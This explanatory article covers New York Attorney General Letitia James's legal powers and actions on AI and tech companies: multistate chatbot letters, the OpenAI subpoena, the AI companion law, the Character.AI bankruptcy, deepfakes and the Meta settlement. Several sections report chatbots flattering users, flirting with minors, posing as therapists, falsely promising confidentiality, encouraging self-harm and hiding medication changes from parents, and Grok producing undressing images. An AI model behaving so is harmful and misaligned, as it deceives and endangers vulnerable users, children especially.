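# Letitia James on AI Harms and State AI Regulation

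## The attorney general's office and its powers over technology companies

Letitia James is the Attorney General of New York, the elected head of the state's Department of Law, and represents the state in court. She has signed letters warning chatbot companies about harm to their users and sued Meta over the mental health of children. Starting January 1, 2027, her office will also enforce the RAISE Act, a New York law regulating the companies that train the most capable AI models. Her views on AI matter because her office helps write the laws on business in one of the largest American states and enforces them against companies based both there and elsewhere.

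James, a former public defender, represented a Brooklyn district on the New York City Council from 2004 to 2013 and was the city's Public Advocate, an elected watchdog, from 2014 to 2018. She was elected attorney general in 2018 and took office on January 1, 2019. WAMC's *New York Attorney General James wins reelection to third term* (2026) reported that she won a third term on November 3, 2026, over Saritha Komatireddy, a Republican and former federal prosecutor. AI was not a main theme of the race. *Making their case* (Clukey, 2026) reported that James promised to keep suing social media companies over their effects on children, alongside work on guns, drugs and prices. Komatireddy accused her of using the office against political opponents. James, who has brought more than 80 suits against the Trump administration, replied in a debate that politics "stops at the door" of her office.

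### Legal powers

Most of what James can force a company to do requires a court order. Her office investigates, then sues or settles under threat of a lawsuit, so her power depends on what each statute lets her ask a court to do.

The attorney general's broadest power comes from section 63(12) of the state's Executive Law. The provision, as published in Justia's *NY Exec L § 63* (2025), lets the attorney general go to the state supreme court, which is a trial court in New York, on five days' notice when a business engages in "repeated fraudulent or illegal acts" or in persistent fraud or illegality. The statute defines fraud widely, to include concealment, false promises and unconscionable contract terms. Conduct counts as "repeated" if it affects more than one person, a standard that an app making the same false promise to every user would easily meet. The court can order the business to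 stop, return money and pay damages.

Jane Azia, who ran the office's consumer bureau, described how it uses section 63(12) in a 2024 webinar with James. The law firm Kelley Drye summarized the webinar in *What We Learned from … New York*. The office takes the view that repeated violations of any federal, state or local law fall under 63(12), so the attorney general can use it to bring a case over breaches of another statute. Courts may make a defendant give up its profits, put a monitor or receiver over the business, or freeze its assets. The proceeding is quick, closer to a judgment on the papers than to a full trial.

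Section 63(12) sets no fixed penalty, and awards can be very large or be overturned on appeal. James initially won more than $400 million in her civil fraud suit against Donald Trump, her best-known use of the section. A divided appeals court upheld the finding of liability but threw out the award as excessive, and both sides appealed again.

Section 349 of the General Business Law is New York's main consumer protection law, and it needs no pattern of repeated conduct. For decades it covered only deceptive practices. The FAIR Business Practices Act, in force since February 17, 2026, added "unfair" and "abusive" ones. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 349* gives the new definitions. A practice is unfair when it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that people cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. A practice is abusive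 when it materially interferes with a person's ability to understand a term or condition of a product. It is also abusive when it takes unreasonable advantage of a person's

- lack of understanding of a product's material risks, costs or conditions;
- inability to protect their own interests in choosing or using it; or
- reasonable reliance on the business to act in their interests.

The change matters for AI because James no longer has to show that a company misled anyone. The act's language on reliance might cover a chatbot that exploits a lonely user's trust, even if it never lies about itself. That reading is untested, and Lent, Bershteyn and colleagues (2026), in *Businesses Beware*, expect New York judges to look to California and Nevada, which already ban both unfair and abusive practices. They advise companies to review their use of consumers' data in AI-driven advertising and pricing.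 WilmerHale's *Governor Hochul Signs the New York FAIR Business Practices Act Into Law* (2026) lists the more ordinary examples James gave when the governor signed the act: billing by nursing homes and health care companies, obscure fees, and conduct that exploits people with limited English.

Section 349 lets a court stop the practice and order restitution. Section 350-d adds a civil penalty of up to $5,000 for each violation, so the total depends on how a court counts violations. If each affected user counts as one, a company with ten thousand affected users faces up to $50 million in penalties. Sources disagree about when a higher penalty applies, which is $15,000 or three times the restitution, whichever is greater. Lent and colleagues attach it to willful violations. The New York State Senate's *Section 350-D Civil penalty* (2023), which predates the FAIR Act, reserves it for violations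 during an abnormal market disruption, such as a storm or a strike, that leads the governor to declare an emergency.

Section 349 has limits that favor defendants. James must normally send a company notice by certified mail and give it five business days to argue against a suit, though she can skip this step when she seeks urgent relief and finds that notice would not be in the public interest. A company also has a complete defense if federal rules cover the practice and it complies with them. If a federal agency wrote rules for chatbots, a company that followed them could therefore defeat a section 349 claim over the same conduct, even if Congress never displaced state law.

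Private citizens can also sue under section 349, but only over deception. They can recover their actual damages or $50, whichever is greater, and a court can triple the damages, up to $1,000, for a willful or knowing violation. Only the attorney general can bring claims of unfairness or abuse.

The SHIELD Act of 2019, a data security law, applies to any business that holds computerized private information about a New York resident, wherever the business is. The New York State Senate's *Section 899-BB Data security protections* requires "reasonable safeguards," which a business can provide through a program that puts someone in charge, assesses risks, trains staff, binds contractors to the same standards, tests controls and disposes of data the business no longer needs. Small businesses may scale the program to their size. A company that fails to comply automatically violates section 349,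 and James can seek an injunction and the $5,000 penalties.

A related section requires companies to tell people about a breach, generally within 30 days of discovering it. Warshaw Burstein's *Data Breach Liability in New York* gives the penalty as up to $20 for each failed notification, capped at $250,000. A company reaches the cap at 12,500 missed notices, so the fine is small for a service with millions of users. The act's security duties do not mention AI, but an AI company that stores New Yorkers' private information has the same duties as a bank or a shop, unless it already complies with certain other state or federal security rules.

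Both 63(12) and 349 authorize the office to subpoena documents and testimony while it is still deciding whether to sue. A company can ask a court to quash a subpoena, but Azia called that an uphill battle, because courts presume that the office's demands are proper. This may be the office's most useful power in AI cases, since the company holds the evidence of what it knew about a product's risks, such as test results, complaints and internal messages. A company that refuses an ordinary civil subpoena faces a court order to comply. The Executive Law makes refusal a misdemeanor only in a rarer kind of inquiry, into public peace, safety and justice, which needs the governor's approval.

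Most investigations that go well for the office end in a settlement. Azia said her staff hope for a settlement while preparing for litigation. One form of settlement is the assurance of discontinuance, a written promise to stop a practice, which James can accept without filing suit. It may require the company to pay the costs of the investigation. If the company later breaks the promise, the breach counts as prima facie proof that it violated the underlying law, so the company loses unless it can rebut the charge. The more formal alternative is a consent order. Because the company agrees to the terms, a settlement can require product changes that no statute spells out. Under state law, however, James cannot use a settlement to specify who will control how the money is spent, except for restitution to identified victims and a few other cases. This would seem to rule out, for example, a payment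 into a research fund of her choosing.

James can write binding rules only where a statute directs her to. The legislature did this for addictive feeds, which select or rank posts using data about the user or the user's device. Neither section 63(12) nor section 349 gives her power to write rules, so she cannot issue a general code for chatbots on her own authority. The penalty for breaking a rule is set by the statute that authorized it.

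James can also propose laws, and her office has had some success doing so. An Assembly member introduced a version of the SHIELD Act "at request of the Department of Law", according to the New York State Senate's *Stop Hacks and Improve Electronic Data Security Act (SHIELD Act)*. James announced the FAIR bill on March 13, 2025, both houses passed it on June 18, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19. Inside Class Actions' *New York Passes the FAIR Business Practices Act* (2025) notes that the bill changed significantly during the legislative process.

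New York courts had long limited section 349 to "consumer-oriented" conduct, which roughly means conduct aimed at the public rather than a private dispute between two firms. In the FAIR Act, the legislature removed that limit for the attorney general. WilmerHale reports that Hochul's approval memorandum cited an agreement to amend the provision and leave the case law in place. But the text that Public.Law recorded at the end of February 2026 still lets the attorney general sue whether or not a practice is consumer-oriented. This hardly matters for products sold to the public, but it could decide a case about AI tools that one business sells to another.

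### Multistate letters

Many of James's public positions on AI appear in letters she signed with other attorneys general. These multistate letters are not legally binding. The National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG), whose members are the attorneys general of the states and territories, runs a procedure for circulating them. Kelley Drye's *State Attorneys General NAAG About Consumer Protection* explains that attorneys general or their staff draft the letters and use the association to collect signatures.

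Under the procedure that NAAG (2026) published in May, a letter's sponsors must include at least two Democratic and two Republican attorneys general. The sponsors supply the letter and a "Dear Colleague" summary, and allow at least ten business days for replies. Once the letter has been circulated, any change to its text, even to the grammar, voids every signature and requires a fresh circulation. Each office then logs in and confirms or rejects. If 36 or more sign, NAAG sends the letter on its own letterhead. If fewer sign, NAAG returns the signed letter to the sponsors and the states send it themselves. NAAG's *Sign on Letter Process* (2025) set the same threshold.

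A position with thirty-six signatures on NAAG letterhead therefore has support in both parties. A letter from Democrats alone cannot go through this procedure, so its sponsors have to organize it some other way.

NAAG describes the letters as a way to inform the federal government, to support or oppose federal legislation and policy, and to make requests of companies. A letter to a company puts it on notice, so the company will find it hard to plead ignorance if the same harm continues. This matters in private suits under section 349, where a plaintiff can seek triple damages for a knowing violation. A letter also records what dozens of enforcers believe the problem is and what they want done, and a later complaint can quote it. A lawsuit could follow, since every signer has investigative powers in its own state and the states often pool their work. Kelley Drye notes that New York both leads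 and joins multistate investigations. Ignoring a letter is not itself illegal, however, and a state would have to prove in court that the conduct described in the letter broke the law.

The states that lead a multistate letter choose its subject, write the text, settle its demands and answer other states' questions. An office that joins can only accept or decline the text, and its work may amount to reading a draft and clicking a button. Regulatory Oversight's *Bipartisan State AGs Support FTC's Amendments to Negative Option Rule* (2023) describes, for example, how New York and Pennsylvania led a bipartisan coalition of 26 attorneys general in 2023 in support of a federal rule on subscriptions that renew automatically. That letter is good evidence of what James's office cared about. Her signature on a letter that another state wrote shows that she agreed with it, or at least did not object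 enough to stay out, but not that the ideas were hers.

### The 2024 symposium on generative AI

James set out an early view of AI in 2024, before most of her actions against AI companies. On April 12, her office held a private symposium, "The Next Decade of Generative AI: Fostering Opportunities While Regulating Risks", on AI systems that produce new text, images, audio or video. Academics, policymakers, advocates and industry representatives spoke on panels alongside officials from her office. Her office released a report on August 5, which NY1's *N.Y. AG report outlines benefits, risks of AI ahead of potential regulation* (2024) presented as preparation for legislation in Albany.

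The most concrete benefit was in medicine. *NY Attorney General Unveils Key Findings from Generative AI Symposium* (Werner, 2024) reports that experts described AI that reads mammograms and spots signs of cancer risk up to five years sooner than older methods, and that they insisted doctors stay in charge. Speakers also saw uses in education and communications. In a passage that CoinGeek quotes, the office mentioned routine administrative tasks and warned that the risks needed attention "before it is too late".

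The first of those risks was false information. Chatbots can "hallucinate", or produce false statements, and the panelists worried that deepfakes would mislead voters in the coming elections. Another concern was government agencies' use of algorithms to review applications, because discrimination is hard to find or correct when nobody can see how a system reaches its results. Speakers also discussed privacy, the use of copyrighted work without payment, training data that leaves out some groups, and "model collapse", the decline in quality when developers train models on the output of other models.

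In the spring of 2024, James's office treated AI mostly as a problem of misinformation, bias and data, which are familiar subjects for a consumer protection and civil rights enforcer. Werner's account of the day includes neither children's attachment to chatbots nor catastrophic misuse of the most advanced models, both of which later became large parts of James's work on AI.

The participants broadly favored labels on AI-generated material, audits, bias testing and public education. They disagreed about the form of regulation. Some wanted a national framework like the European Union's AI Act, which sets rules across the economy, and others wanted each agency to write rules for its own field. Because the report collects the views of a mixed group, it is weak evidence of what James herself thought. In her statement on its release, she said AI was being "utilized to improve our lives, but also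 sow chaos and confusion", and she wanted government to "properly regulate" it so that New Yorkers would get the benefits with safeguards against the harm. She did not say which form of regulation she preferred.

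## Chatbots, children and vulnerable users

Children's use of chatbots hardly came up at James's 2024 symposium, but sixteen months later she signed a multistate letter on the subject.

### The August 2025 letter

On August 25, 2025, the National Association of Attorneys General (2025) sent the chief executives of 13 AI companies a letter from 44 attorneys general. Eight of the companies make general assistants: OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic, xAI, Perplexity AI and Apple. The other five, Character Technologies, Replika, Luka, Chai AI and Nomi AI, make AI companions, which are chatbots built to keep up a personal or emotional relationship with the user. James signed the letter but did not lead it. According to the association's press release, the attorneys general of Illinois, Tennessee and the two Carolinas sponsored it.

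The letter followed a Reuters investigation of Meta. Engadget's *US Attorneys General tell AI companies they 'will be held accountable'* explains that Reuters had obtained an internal Meta document of chatbot guidelines. According to the attorneys general, the guidelines allowed assistants to "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children" as young as eight. They wrote that they were "uniformly revolted" and that the conduct appeared to break their states' criminal laws, but did not name the laws.

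The attorneys general also cited three other cases. In May 2025, many of them had written to Meta about chatbots with celebrity personas that exposed children to sexual content. The other two cases were lawsuits, whose claims they described as allegations. One, against Google, alleged that a highly sexualized chatbot had steered a teenager toward suicide, and the other alleged that a Character.AI chatbot had hinted to a teenager that he should kill his parents.

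The attorneys general asked for no particular safeguard in the letter and set no deadline. They argued that companies have legal duties to children as consumers, and that conduct illegal for a person is not excused when a machine does it. They admitted that government had acted too slowly on social media, and ended with a threat: "If you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it."

### The December 2025 letter

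The second letter, dated December 9, 2025, went to the same 13 companies and quoted the first. It had 42 signatories, covered adults as well as children, and made specific demands. California, Tennessee and North Carolina signed the August letter but not the December one.

James announced the letter on December 10, and MLex's *Major tech companies face push from US states for chatbot safeguards* (2025) describes it as coming from her and 41 others. But the attorneys general of Pennsylvania, New Jersey, West Virginia and Massachusetts led it, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General in Letter* (2025). The companies were to send their answers to staff in Pennsylvania and New Jersey and arrange meetings with those two offices. James contributed a statement that companies "must do more to stop their AI chatbots from exploiting children",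 quoted in Werner's *Bipartisan Group of Attorneys General Urges Big Tech to Add Safeguards* (2025).

The full text, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2025), defines its two main terms in footnotes. A model is sycophantic when it "single-mindedly pursues human approval", for example by flattering users, validating their doubts, fueling their anger or urging them to act on impulse. A delusional output is one that is "either false or likely to mislead the user", including one in which the chatbot presents itself as human. Read literally, the second definition is broad enough to cover both a wrong date in a history answer and a chatbot telling a psychotic user he is sane.

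The attorneys general blamed sycophancy partly on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers that score well. People tend to rate agreement highly, so the model can learn to agree with them even when they are wrong. The letter cited good evidence for this, OpenAI's own account of how users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had made a model more sycophantic.

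The letter linked chatbots to six deaths:

- a 76-year-old from New Jersey;
- a 35-year-old from Florida;
- a 56-year-old from Connecticut and his 83-year-old mother, in a murder-suicide;
- a 14-year-old from Florida, by suicide; and
- a 16-year-old from California, by suicide.

It also cited domestic violence, poisoning and hospitalizations for psychosis. In conversations on accounts registered to children, chatbots had simulated sexual activity, encouraged eating disorders and drug use, and threatened adults who tried to separate a child from the bot. One had told a user to stop taking prescribed psychiatric medication and explained how to hide this from their parents. Most of these examples come from a single report on Character.AI by the advocacy group ParentsTogether Action, and most of the evidence on the deaths comes from news stories. This evidence was enough to justify questioning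 the companies, but a state would need stronger evidence to prove in court that a chatbot caused a death.

The attorneys general argued that the companies might be breaking laws that require warnings about risks, prohibit defective products and unfair or deceptive practices, and protect children's privacy online. They said the companies might also be breaking criminal laws against encouraging crime, coercing suicide, corrupting minors and giving mental health advice without a license. Their examples came from states such as Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Kentucky. They cited no New York statute, not even the state's month-old law on AI companions.

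They asked the companies to commit by January 16, 2026, to 16 safeguards:

1. Adopt policies on sycophantic and delusional outputs, and train the people who rate answers.
2. Test models for these outputs before release.
3. Recall a product if the company cannot stop dangerous outputs.
4. Keep a warning permanently visible on the screen where users type.
5. Adopt policies against "dark patterns", or designs that manipulate users.
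6. Separate decisions about safety from decisions about revenue.
7. Name the executives responsible, and tie performance measures to safety.
8. Accept independent audits and child-safety assessments, and let outsiders test models before release and publish what they find.
9. Publish incidents, response times, changes to training and complaint statistics.
10. Notify users who were exposed to potentially harmful outputs.
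11. Report datasets and the areas where a model may be biased, sycophantic or delusional.
12. Commit publicly to releasing safety test results before a launch.
13. Provide complaint channels, and protect workers who raise concerns.
14. Block outputs to children's accounts that encourage grooming, drugs, violence, self-harm or secrecy from parents.
15. Publish a protocol on whether and when to report worrying chats to parents, police or mental health professionals.
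16. Adapt conversations to the user's age.

Some of these safeguards were close to what companies already did. OpenAI had in effect recalled a model update in April 2025, when it withdrew an overly flattering version of GPT-4o. Independent audits that regulators could review were a much larger request. The last safeguard depends on age assurance, meaning any method of establishing whether a user is an adult, but the letter did not specify one. Protecting users' privacy also conflicts somewhat with reporting their chats to parents or the police.

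Character.AI made one of the largest product changes of this period. In 2025 it stopped letting users under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots, according to Giella in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. The company said it was taking "extraordinary steps" that were in many respects more conservative than its peers'. The letters may have contributed, but Character.AI was also facing lawsuits from families and investigations by several states.

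### Legal theories and the free-speech objection

Both letters assume that existing law covers what chatbots say. The safest way to test this is to sue over what the company says instead, as Florida did in June 2026. *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, describes how the state asked a court to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe, which Florida considers a deceptive practice. EPIC supports the general argument that no law exempts AI. The First Amendment gives little protection to false advertising, so OpenAI's better defense would be that its claims were true, or too vague to mislead anyone.

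A legal claim based on the chatbot's own words is harder to win. If a chatbot says it is a licensed therapist, the statement is false and a user may rely on it. But the company can answer that it never made or approved the statement, and that it told users not to trust what the characters say. A state would have to persuade a court that a company is responsible for the statements its product generates.

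Private plaintiffs have also argued that a chatbot can be a defective product. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) summarizes seven such suits, which two advocacy groups filed in California in November 2025. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative". They locate the fault in the product's design rather than in any one sentence it produced. But product liability claims normally belong to the people a product injured, so this theory is less useful to James than consumer protection law.

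Critics object that a chatbot's answers are speech, and that American courts rarely let anyone punish speech for its effect on the listener. Character Technologies made this argument in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the suit over the 14-year-old in Florida, claiming that its users had a First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's output. In May 2025, the federal judge declined to hold at that early stage that the output was speech, and let the product claims proceed as far as they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas it expressed. The ruling does not bind New York's courts, but it suggests that states are more likely to succeed with complaints about design, such as missing age checks, than with complaints about what a chatbot said.

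James could also use New York's new ban on unfair practices against chatbot companies. A child in a long conversation with a chatbot that repeatedly claims to be human would be a strong example of a user who could not reasonably avoid an injury. The company would probably answer that the product's benefits outweigh the harm, pointing to the many people who use it safely, and it could still raise the free-speech objection.

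### OpenAI: the investigation and other states' lawsuits

James went beyond letters on June 12, 2026, when her office served OpenAI with a subpoena as part of an investigation by 42 attorneys general, according to Stan (2026), in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*. The subpoena sought records on advertising, user engagement, health and consumer data, and the treatment of minors and the elderly. *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal's list of the subpoena's subjects, which also includes "model sycophancy", the main complaint of the December letter.

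OpenAI told Bloomberg that it took the concerns "seriously" and would "engage constructively". The company had filed confidentially to go public only days earlier, at a valuation of $852 billion. That probably gave the states some extra leverage, since investors would want to know how much the investigation could cost.

Other states sued OpenAI first. On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each filed suit in its own courts. Five of the eight had signed the December letter, and West Virginia had helped lead it. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states shared lawyers and that large passages of the complaints are identical.

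The states mainly accuse OpenAI of presenting its products as safe when they were harmful, especially to children. The complaints describe chatbots that encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. The states argue that OpenAI used sycophancy and imitation of human emotion to keep users engaged, much as states had argued about social media before Meta settled with them in August. They also accuse the company of using children's data without proper consent. Iowa added a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own.

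According to Bernard and Hendrix, OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with states on industry-wide policies. James has so far subpoenaed OpenAI but not sued it. The documents OpenAI produces could support a later New York case.

### New York's AI companion law

New York also has a law written specifically for chatbots. Governor Hochul included it in her 2025 budget, and it took effect on November 5, 2025, as Article 47 of the General Business Law. It covers systems that simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship with a user, as Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* explains. To qualify, a system must

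- remember earlier conversations and preferences to personalize later ones;
- ask emotional questions that the user did not prompt; and
- keep up a dialogue about personal matters.

The law exempts customer service bots and systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help. It clearly covers Character.AI and Replika, but whether it covers a general assistant such as ChatGPT is harder to decide. Such an assistant may remember users and discuss their private lives, but its maker can argue that it sells the product as a tool for work.

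An operator must make reasonable efforts to detect and respond to suicidal thoughts and self-harm, including by referring the user to crisis services. It must also tell users that they are talking to AI, not a human. According to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*, this notice must appear at the start of each interaction and at least every three hours in a long session. A teenager who talks to a companion for two hours a night would see only the opening notice.

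Only the attorney general can enforce the law, whereas California's similar statute lets individuals sue. James can ask a court for an injunction and for penalties of up to $15,000 a day, which go to a suicide prevention fund. Fenwick's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect* gives the same maximum. A full year of violations would cost a company at most about $5.5 million. That threatens a large company less than section 349 does, because penalties under that section can grow with the number of users affected.

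The companion law does not ban any topic or opinion, so it is less vulnerable to a free-speech challenge than a rule about what chatbots may say. But its scope is narrow, and it does not require age checks or prohibit a companion chatbot from flirting with a child, the conduct that prompted the August letter. Separate legislation (S9051B in the Senate and A10379C in the Assembly) restricts unsafe chatbot features for children starting in June 2027. Until then, a New York case about romantic role-play with a minor would have to rest mostly on general consumer protection law.

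### The Character.AI bankruptcy

Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. Its plan to sell its assets raised the question of what a buyer could do with millions of private conversations. On October 14, James and 39 other attorneys general filed a notice with the court to tell bidders about unresolved legal problems and preserve the states' right to object later. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) points out that the notice was neither a lawsuit nor a formal objection to a sale.

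Several states had been investigating Character.AI since a 2024 wrongful death suit over a child's suicide, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The attorneys general said they had found chatbots that posed as licensed professionals, showed children sexual and violent material, and gave harmful answers to users who discussed self-harm. No court has ruled on these findings. The notice also cited a test by two consumer groups, which Jones (2026) describes in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*. A chatbot posing as a therapist had promised the tester, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." The company was now offering users' conversations for sale, which makes the promise a strong example of a chatbot's own words as a deceptive practice.

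The local news report *New York AG seeks child safety and privacy safeguards in Character.AI bankruptcy* (2026) sets out what James and the others wanted from a sale. They asked for

- effective age checks and safeguards against harmful content;
- clear disclosure of how the company uses data;
- a way for users to see or delete their information before the sale; and
- limits on using private conversations for AI training or other commercial purposes without valid consent.

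They worried in particular that a buyer could reverse the company's voluntary limits on minors. A buyer would still have to keep the suicide protocol and the reminders for New York users, because the companion law requires them of any operator.

On November 20, attorneys general from 41 states, including New York, and the District of Columbia followed the states' earlier warning by opposing the planned sale of users' data. The auction was set for December 1. Maryland's attorney general, Anthony Brown, said the company was offering children's "innermost thoughts and deepest fears" to the highest bidder without meaningful safeguards. Jones wanted the court to pause the sale of the AI models as well, because the company may have built them with data it had no right to collect. Deleting chats from a database does not remove what a model has already learned from them.

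Any sale needs the approval of Judge Brendan Shannon, who is hearing the case. One possible condition is to exclude the accounts and data of users under 18. That would meet part of the states' objection, but adults' conversations would still go to the buyer. The exclusion would also work only if the company knew which users were children. The states warned in October that users could get around its limits on minors, and the chats of a child who signed up as an adult might still be sold.

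## Deepfakes, addictive feeds and automated pricing

Deepfakes are realistic images, videos or voice recordings made or altered with AI. They can harm people who have never used the tool that produced them, whereas chatbots mostly affect their users.

### Deepfakes

In September 2023, the attorneys general of all 50 states, including James, wrote to congressional leaders about AI-made images of child sexual abuse. South Carolina's Alan Wilson led the effort. The signers worried about pictures of real children that software has sexualized, new pictures of children who were abused in the past, and pictures of children who do not exist. Images of invented children are the hardest to ban. In 2002, the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on "virtual" child pornography, partly because making it harmed no real child, although obscenity laws can still apply.

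The attorneys general asked Congress to set up an expert commission on how AI can be used to exploit children, and then to extend the existing bans to cover AI-made material. In 2025 Congress instead passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of a person without consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal requirement.

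James's work on elections has consisted mainly of warnings. Before the November 2024 vote, her office told New Yorkers to be wary of AI-made images, videos and calls. A robocall that January had imitated President Biden's voice and told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in their primary. Her office also asked several chatbots about voting, and they often answered wrongly. A 2024 change to New York's election law requires a label on deceptive AI-made media in political messages and lets candidates depicted in such media go to court to stop it.

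Her office has also warned investors about fake videos that appear to show celebrities recommending investments. In June 2025, James led a bipartisan multistate letter urging Meta to act against Facebook ads that used the names and faces of famous investors to draw people into scams. A state can reach the platform that sells the ads much more easily than the scammers, who are often anonymous and abroad.

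The largest deepfake episode so far involved Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok to undress women, and sometimes children, in photographs that other people had posted, and Grok published the results. On January 23, James and 34 other attorneys general wrote to xAI. They wanted the company to

- make Grok unable to produce such images;
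- remove those it had already made;
- act against the users who had asked for them; and
- let people on X stop Grok from editing their pictures.

By then, xAI had already limited image generation on X to paying subscribers and said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing. A paywall reduces the number of images but does not help the people shown in the rest. California went further on its own, opening an investigation on January 14 and ordering xAI to stop two days later.

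New York's laws on intimate deepfakes mostly give power to people other than James. Since 2023, section 245.15 of the Penal Law has made it a misdemeanor to share a sexual deepfake of someone without consent and with intent to harm them. Local district attorneys normally bring those cases. Section 52-c of the Civil Rights Law lets the person depicted sue. James's best route against a company would be section 63(12), which lets her sue over repeated illegality. The company might invoke Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, but that defense is weaker when the company's own model made the picture.

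Since June 2026, section 396-b of the General Business Law has required advertisers to disclose a "synthetic performer", with penalties of $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones. The term means an AI-made figure who looks like a human performer but is not recognizable as any real performer. The requirement therefore does not cover a fake video of a famous investor, which James would have to treat as ordinary false advertising.

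### The lawsuit against Meta

James's biggest result against a technology company came from a case about social media feeds. Nearly every attorney general in the country began investigating the industry together in 2021, according to the Wisconsin Department of Justice. On October 24, 2023, James and 32 other attorneys general sued Meta in federal court in California, as Finger Lakes Daily News' *AG James Joins Federal Lawsuit Against Meta* reported.

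The states argued that Instagram and Facebook's recommendation algorithms, endless scrolling, autoplay and constant notifications kept children using the apps compulsively, and that visible "like" counts and cosmetic filters encouraged them to compare themselves with others. They also alleged that Meta deceived the public by saying its platforms were safe for teenagers when its own research showed otherwise, and by publishing low figures for harmful content when its internal user surveys found far more. Finally, they claimed that Meta had collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent, which federal law forbids.

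Meta replied that it had built more than 30 tools for teenagers and their parents, and that the states should have worked with the industry on common standards. In court, it relied on Section 230 and the First Amendment. In 2024, the judge blocked some of the design claims under Section 230 but let the deception claims continue. In March 2026, Meta lost a separate case in New Mexico, with a penalty of up to $375 million. It said it would appeal and remained "confident in our record of protecting teens online", according to TheWrap's *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case*.

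The multistate trial began on August 18, 2026, and Meta settled eight days later. It agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion over ten years, which Hong (2026), in *Meta’s $17.1 billion settlement will be over 12-times larger*, describes as the largest settlement with a single company in the history of James's office. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main changes for users under 18:

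- a two-hour daily limit, which only a parent can lift;
- a block on using the apps from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift;
- no notifications by default from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. or during school hours;
- no like counts and no cosmetic-surgery filters; and
- the option of a feed that is not personalized.

Meta must also improve how it detects children, answer 90 percent of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours, and give an independent auditor broad access. A court must approve the deal. If other platforms accept similar terms, the daily allowance will fall to one hour and the overnight block will lengthen to run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Meta has a commercial reason to want its rivals to accept, since teenagers who reach their limit on Instagram could otherwise switch to another platform. PBS's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*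 notes that the company urged its rivals to follow.

Reports of the case give different numbers of states because they count different groups. Thirty-three attorneys general filed the federal suit in 2023, and Hong counts 29 in the suit at the time of the settlement. Other states had sued Meta separately, and the settlement also resolved those cases, bringing the total to 51 attorneys general. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) lists 47 states, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico, American Samoa and the Northern Mariana Islands. Florida, New Mexico and Texas are missing from California's list.

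The totals also differ. Newsday (2026) put the payment at up to $18 billion. The higher figure probably includes a second settlement over Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. The Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General Jay Jones Announces a $17 Billion Landmark Settlement with Meta* (2026) describes that settlement as additional money.

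Fox 5 NY's *Meta’s landmark $18 billion settlement* reports that New York will receive $78.9 million a year for ten years, and up to $34.0 million more a year if certain conditions are met, for a maximum of $1.13 billion. The Cambridge Analytica claims add $29.9 million. James said the money was meant for mental health services, education and repairing the harm of social media, but the terms allow New York to use it for any lawful purpose.

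Fox 5 NY also says that New York co-led the litigation, but the California announcement lists it only as one of the states that joined the settlement. James was clearly part of the case from its first day in court, but several other states could claim as much credit for the result.

### The SAFE for Kids Act

The settlement binds only Meta. New York's SAFE for Kids Act, which Governor Hochul signed in June 2024, applies to any platform that relies heavily on addictive feeds. The legislature left James to write the detailed rules. She proposed them in September 2025, and she and Hochul announced the final version on July 28, 2026. The rules take effect on January 25, 2027.

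A personalized feed counts as addictive only if it shows media that other users made or shared, according to Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules*. Search results, private messages and posts that a user has expressly asked for do not count. A platform is covered if its monthly active users spend at least 20 percent of their time on such feeds over any six-month period. A video app built around recommendations would easily meet that threshold, but a shop with a small page of customer posts probably would not.

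A covered platform may not show a New Yorker an addictive feed until it establishes that the user is an adult or obtains a parent's consent. It needs separate consent to send a minor notifications about the feed between midnight and 6 a.m. Each violation can cost up to $5,000.

The rules let each platform choose its age assurance methods. ZwillGen's *New York’s Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* (2026) explains the three permitted types. Age estimation judges a physical or behavioral trait, for instance from a selfie. Age inference uses other information, such as activity on the platform or the history of an email address. Age verification checks an identity document or official record. At least one method must work without government ID, and an accredited outside body must test every method each year.

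The rules allow a platform's age-check method to wrongly classify up to 1 percent of children aged 8 to 13 as adults, and up to 15 percent of 17-year-olds. The looser limit makes sense because a 17-year-old's face looks much like an 18-year-old's, but it means that roughly one in seven 17-year-olds could keep the personalized feed even if the platform fully complies.

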